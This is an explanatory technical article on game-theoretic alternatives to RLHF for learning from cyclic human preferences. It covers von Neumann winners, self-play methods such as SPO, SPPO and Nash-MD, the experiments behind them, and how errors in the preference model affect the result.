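Swamy and colleagues prove that standard RLHF can miss the von Neumann winner even with perfect data. In their example, a beats b in 70% of comparisons, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The margins (win rate minus loss rate) are 0.4, 1 and 1, so the von Neumann winner has probability 5/12 on a, 5/12 on b and 1/6 on c.

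They take the fitted rewards to be 1 for b and 0 for both a and c. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the trained model also gives a and c equally often, so it cannot match the von Neumann winner. They justify these rewards by calling b the Copeland winner, but each answer beats exactly one rival, so all three tie. Answer b leads only by Borda score, which their formula measures here.

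The conclusion still holds with an actual Bradley-Terry fit, which gives scores of about 0.42 for b, 0 for c and −0.42 for a. RLHF therefore makes c more likely than a at any strength of the drift penalty, whereas under the von Neumann winner, a is 2.5 times as likely as c.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also fails on this example. This popular method skips the separate reward model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the comparisons. Its predicted odds of one answer beating another depend on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The winner's probabilities imply that b usually beats c, which is right, and that a usually beats c with the same odds, which is wrong every time. The second prediction worsens the fit more than the first improves it, so even a model that gives all answers equally often fits the data better than the winner, and DPO never selects the winner.

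The example is extreme because no population of people with consistent rankings could produce it. Everyone prefers b to c and c to a, so the 70% who prefer a to b must have cyclic preferences. But the 40/35/25 population, in which everyone has a consistent ranking, illustrates the same point, because the reward model ranks b first and the winner gives b the least weight.

The proof covers a single round of fitting. Swamy and colleagues accept that RLHF or DPO may also reach the winner on average if developers keep collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers and refitting, because the rewards would then shift during training much as they do in SPO.

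Fresh comparisons also help when preferences have no cycles. Swamy and colleagues imagine a model that fills the gaps in "The ... orbits around the ...". The recorded data contain only the preference for "moon, earth" over "moon, sun". Two versions of the model occasionally start with "earth" by mistake, after which one continues with "sun" and the other with "earth". Both versions give the recorded sentences the same probabilities, so DPO cannot distinguish them. SPO and ordinary RLHF with a reward model both sample new sentences and have them judged, so either would soon find the nonsensical "The earth orbits around the earth".

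### The experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simple choice problems and simulated robots. Computer programs supplied all the preferences, and none of the experiments used a language model. In most experiments, the baseline was a reward model that scores single steps, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula and updated throughout training. SPO and the baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network, so they differed only in where the reward came from.

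**Three-option cycles.** The simulated population had three groups, each with an opinion about only one pair of options. The winner's weight on each option then equals the share of people who care about the other two. SPO ran for 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000. Across a range of group sizes, its choices averaged over all of training matched the winner almost exactly. The reward-model baseline always settled on a single option. Updating the reward model less often made the baseline settle too early on an arbitrary option, and updating it more often made training unstable.

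This is good evidence for the theorem, which is about averages. It says less about the practical algorithm, which returns a single policy.

The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. The program compared trajectories by where the robot ended up. Direction counted for 70% of the comparison. Each final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so these preferences formed a cycle. Distance from the start counted for the other 30%, up to a limit of 10 units. Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the winner exactly, but by symmetry it should favour no direction, and it should keep away from the centre.

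In all ten runs, the robot's final positions over the course of training traced a circle with a radius of about 10. But at any one time the robot favoured a particular direction, which slowly rotated. So the average policy looked like the winner, although the individual policies did not.

The preference program in the paper's appendix also violates the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, if two trajectories both end more than 10 units out, the program counts each as the winner on distance. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but the result is still informative because an even spread of directions remains an equilibrium of the altered game.

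**Preferences from a known reward.** The remaining experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with standard tasks. In the simplest experiment, the trajectory with the higher total reward was always preferred. SPO learned as fast as the reward-model baseline or faster, even though such preferences should suit a reward model perfectly. In a task where a one-legged hopper has to stand up, the baseline barely improved.

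One likely reason is that the reward model had to estimate the value of single steps from judgments of whole trajectories. Earlier work often collected judgments of short snippets instead. When Swamy and colleagues tried snippets, the reward model did better on some tasks and worse on others.

SPO used about 1 million comparisons here and the baseline used 2.5 million, although the researchers had not tried to minimise either number. Even 1 million is far more than people could reasonably provide, so in practice a trained preference model would have to make most of the comparisons.

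Swamy and colleagues simulated disagreement between annotators by reversing each verdict with a fixed probability ε. This multiplies every margin by 1 − 2ε, so as long as ε is below one half, the winner stays the same but becomes harder to find. On average, SPO fell to the baseline's level only when its flipping probability was 0.1 higher, though it did worse than the baseline on some tasks. The researchers describe the two methods as comparable under noise.

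In the non-Markovian test, the better trajectory was the one that earned more reward in its first three quarters, provided that its total in the last quarter stayed below a threshold. A reward for single steps cannot express this, because whether a step in the last quarter pushes the total over the threshold depends on how much the policy has already earned in that quarter. SPO learned the behaviour even though its policy saw only the current state.

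This preference contains no cycle, though, and a reward model that scored whole trajectories could represent it. The same is true of the tests with known rewards and the tests with flipped verdicts. All three show that a win rate against recent attempts is a practical training signal, but only the three-option problems and the Ant robot experiment test whether SPO can find a winner that must randomize.

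## Applying the idea to language models

Each prompt has its own possible answers and margins, so a single language model has to represent a different lottery for every prompt. Self-play needs more comparisons than people could give, so a preference model usually supplies them instead. Given a prompt and two answers, it estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first.

Munos, Valko and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In this game, both players' equilibrium strategy is the von Neumann winner. They suggest building the preference model by prompting a language model to choose between two answers, then training it further on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference model learns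 the true percentage for each pair, regardless of which pairs the developers collected. A reward model's scores would still depend on that selection. But with limited data, a preference model is also less accurate on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data.

The game requires the chances of y beating y′ and of y′ beating y to sum to one. A judge with position bias violates this, but averaging its verdicts over both orders fixes the problem.

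### The regularised game

Because the preference model may be wrong about unfamiliar text, Munos and colleagues keep the policy close to a starting model μ. If one player uses policy π and the other uses ρ, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ ρ) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(ρ, μ)

Each player pays for its own drift from μ and gains from the other's, and τ sets the price. This game always has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised winner, which satisfies

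π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

This is the formula for ordinary RLHF, except that the reward for y is its chance of beating the trained policy. The policy therefore appears on both sides of the equation.

The penalty changes which lottery wins. For the 40/35/25 population, with a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the solutions are:

| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.317 |
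| 0.1 | 0.439 | 0.322 | 0.238 |
| 0.01 | 0.506 | 0.212 | 0.283 |
| no penalty | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

With a strong penalty, the policy barely moves, so its probabilities follow the Borda order, as the rewards do in SPO's first round. The policy gets close to the von Neumann winner only when the penalty is weak.

### SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization

Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPPO, has almost the same name as SPO, but Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed it independently and designed it for language models. It starts from the Hedge update, in which each answer's probability grows with its win rate against the current policy πₜ. In logarithms, the update is

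log(πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y)) = η·P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z

where η is the step size and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Calculating Z exactly would mean summing over every possible text. Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2 and train the network to minimise

(log(π(y) / πₜ(y)) − η·(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2))²

An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should become more likely. Replacing log Z with η/2 is exact only if every answer ties with the current policy; otherwise log Z is larger.

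In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt and the preference model compares them all. Training then uses only the answers with the best and worst average scores. DPO would train the model to widen the gap between their likelihoods, which can happen even if the better answer becomes less likely. SPPO gives each answer its own target, so the better one should become more likely and the worse one less likely.

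*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) approximates the same kind of update by training on pairs of answers, which makes the normalizing constant Z cancel. In its experiments, GPT-4 judged the answers and also wrote some of them. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version is essentially DPO repeated over several rounds.

### Making the final model settle

Like SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization have guarantees only for the average of all the policies from training. The latest policy can keep circling the von Neumann winner without converging to it. Averaging the networks' weights would avoid storing every model, but it only approximates averaging their output probabilities.

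Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this for the regularised game. Before each update, it blends the current policy with the starting model, then trains the policy against the blend. After T updates, the KL divergence between the regularised winner and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates when τ is 0.1 and 800,000 when τ is 0.01. A smaller τ therefore brings the target closer to the von Neumann winner but makes the guaranteed convergence much slower. The proof also assumes that the policy is a table in which the probability of every answer can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of language models.

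*Magnetic Preference Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, removes the bias by moving the reference. The algorithm approaches the regularised winner, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and starts again. Here are the first rounds for the 40/35/25 population, if τ is 0.1 and each round reaches its regularised winner exactly:

| Round | a | b | c | KL divergence from the von Neumann winner |
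|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.322 | 0.238 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.255 | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.198 | 0.235 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.169 | 0.271 | 0.007 |

The policy still circles but spirals inwards. Wang and colleagues prove that every exact round brings it closer to a von Neumann winner, provided the first reference gives every answer some probability. Within a round, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update. Convergence is slower over the whole sequence of rounds, where the number of updates needed to reach an error of δ grows like 1/δ², according to a comparison in Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*.

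Moving the reference policy also weakens the penalty's protection, because over many rounds the policy can drift into text for which the preference model is inaccurate. So whether developers should treat the regularised winner as biased or as the right answer depends on how much they trust the preference model.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the regularised winner as the goal. It adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, which steadies training without changing the goal. Its guarantee covers the final policy and allows for policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. The guarantee assumes, roughly, that the training gradient is small only when the policy is close to its best response. Some simple families of policies satisfy this assumption, but nobody has shown that large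 language models do. The paper's proof for plain self-play, which lacks the second penalty, works only if the original penalty is strong enough.

Chen and colleagues use optimistic multiplicative weights without a penalty. The method first takes a trial step using the previous round's win rates. It then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them for the real step. After an initial phase, the final policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per update.

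This result holds only if some von Neumann winner gives every option a positive probability. The condition fails if even one answer loses to all the others, and a language model can always produce such an answer, for example a string of gibberish. The bound on the initial phase also grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the winner. Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 and 100 options, where it did best, but lacked the computing resources to try it on a language model.

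### Where the gains come from

A model trained by self-play can improve because the method handles cyclic preferences, but also because the model repeatedly trains on judgments of its own new answers. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare self-play with a reward-based method that gets the same new data.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 by training Mistral-7B for three rounds with a small preference model, PairRM, as the judge. They then measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own, correcting for length. SPPO raised this rate from 17.1% to 28.5%. DPO, repeated on the same prompts with PairRM, reached 24.2% in its best round, and a public model trained from the same start with three rounds of DPO scored 26.4%. Repeated DPO therefore gained 7.1 to 9.3 points, compared with 11.4 for SPPO. The difference is weak evidence that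 handling cycles helps, because IPO, which also aims at the von Neumann winner when repeated, ended at only 20.1%.

Tiapkin and colleagues ran a more recent test with Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter judge to guide the training and a separate model, Gemma-3-27B, to judge the results. Nash Prox, the practical version of their method, beat the starting model 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for online DPO, which also trains on fresh answers. Head to head, Nash Prox beat online DPO by 53.4% to 46.6%, a statistically significant difference. But online IPO, which is plain self-play on the regularised game, lost to online DPO by 47.2% to 52.8%. The lead of Nash Prox is therefore more likely to come from its extra stability than from replacing the reward with a game.

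Munos and colleagues had found something similar in 2023 on summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Plain self-play won 48.9% of comparisons with an RLHF model. Nash-MD won between 28% and 60%, depending on how much of the starting model was mixed in. Munos and colleagues caution that the results do not show that either approach is better, because the two used different learned judges. Nash-MD is also slow on text. Tiapkin and colleagues left it out of their language-model test because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

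The clearest benefit in these experiments comes from updating the opponent. In Munos and colleagues' test, a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8% of comparisons with the RLHF model. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers and scored it with a cost model, where lower scores mean safer answers. Three rounds of self-play lowered the score from 6.4 to −11.4 on one set of prompts. Without self-play, the same number of prompts lowered it only to −4.2, which they attribute to overfitting to the opponent. They chose safety because they regard it as a single, well-defined dimension, and preferences along one dimension are unlikely to form cycles. Four rounds improved Llama-3-8B's broader abilities only slightly, raising its average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

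The results were different in an artificial game that Tiapkin and colleagues built so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit the preferences. Online DPO diverged, while Nash Prox came closest to the regularised winner. The choice of method therefore matters when preferences are different enough from what a single score can represent. The language-model tests do not establish that judgments of chatbot answers are that different. They were also research runs on small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the tests from 2024 onwards, so they provide little evidence about large deployed systems.

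### Protecting minority views by mixing answers

Liu and colleagues prove that, with no penalty and no ties, the solution mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gave the same answer would lose to some other answer that a majority preferred. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a fully optimised reward-based model tends to give only its top-scoring answer.

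They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. If three labellers each rank n answers at random, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n. With an even number of labellers, it falls roughly as 1/n. Like their result on cycles, this reflects the chance makeup of a small panel and need not hold in a large population.

Munos and colleagues make a related argument for mixing answers, using an example with three groups of about equal size. The first group prefers answer q to p, the second prefers p to r, and the third prefers r to q. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Suppose the first group grows from 32% to 35% of the population while the other two remain equal to each other. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score switches from always giving p to always giving q. The von Neumann winner's probabilities for p, q and r change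 only from 34%, 34% and 32% to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%.

This is an unreliable way to protect minorities, though. On a question with only two possible answers, a majority of 51% gets its answer every time. With more answers, a minority's favourite gets some probability only if it belongs to a suitable cycle, and that probability need not match the size of the group. A developer who wants to represent several views could, for example, train the model to describe the main positions in one answer. A KL penalty also preserves some variety, whether or not there is a cycle, because the regularised winner gives some probability to every answer that the starting model can give.

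Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where people need consistent, reliable answers. Two users who ask the same question may get opposite advice, which matters most for serious questions, such as medical or legal ones. Language models already sample their words at random, but that usually changes the wording more than the substance.

### The Stackelberg alternative

Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and replies with one that people should prefer. The Leader gains nothing from randomising, because the Follower always sees the actual choice. So without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

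In the 40/35/25 population, the Leader chooses the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. Against their strongest rivals, a is rejected by 60% of people, b by 65% and c by 75%, so the Leader chooses a. The Follower responds to a with c, to c with b, and to b with a. A user who dislikes the first answer can therefore see all three after two revisions, whereas repeated draws from a lottery may produce the same answer again.

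The drawback is that the first answer, used alone, loses to a known alternative. The approach suits cases where the user can ask for a revision, because the training data combine many people's preferences but one person judges the result. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the Follower consistently beat both RLHF and Nash baselines, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower could also improve answers from other models without further training. Part of its advantage over the baselines comes from extra computation, however, since it works from an earlier answer.

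### Errors in the preference model

All these methods find the winner according to the preference model, which only estimates what people want. Liu and colleagues mention follow-up work on noisy preferences by Shi and colleagues (2025), who examine whether game-based training still finds a Condorcet winner and whether it stays within the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it.

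The basic guarantee weakens only slightly when the estimated margins are slightly wrong. Suppose every estimated margin is within ε of the true one. A lottery that beats or ties every answer on the estimated margins can then lose to any answer by at most ε on the true margins, because the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. If one answer truly beats every rival by more than ε, it also beats them all on the estimated margins, so the lottery still always picks it. The lottery puts no weight on answers outside the Smith set if the model correctly predicts which answer wins each comparison between a member and an outsider, however wrong it is about the sizes of the margins.

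The mixture itself is more sensitive to errors in the preference model. In the 40/35/25 population, 60% of people prefer c to a, a margin of 0.20. If the model estimates 49% instead, an error of 0.22 in the margin, a appears to beat both rivals, and the policy changes from a three-way lottery to always choosing a. People would then prefer c to the policy's answer by 0.20, which is within the bound but close to it.
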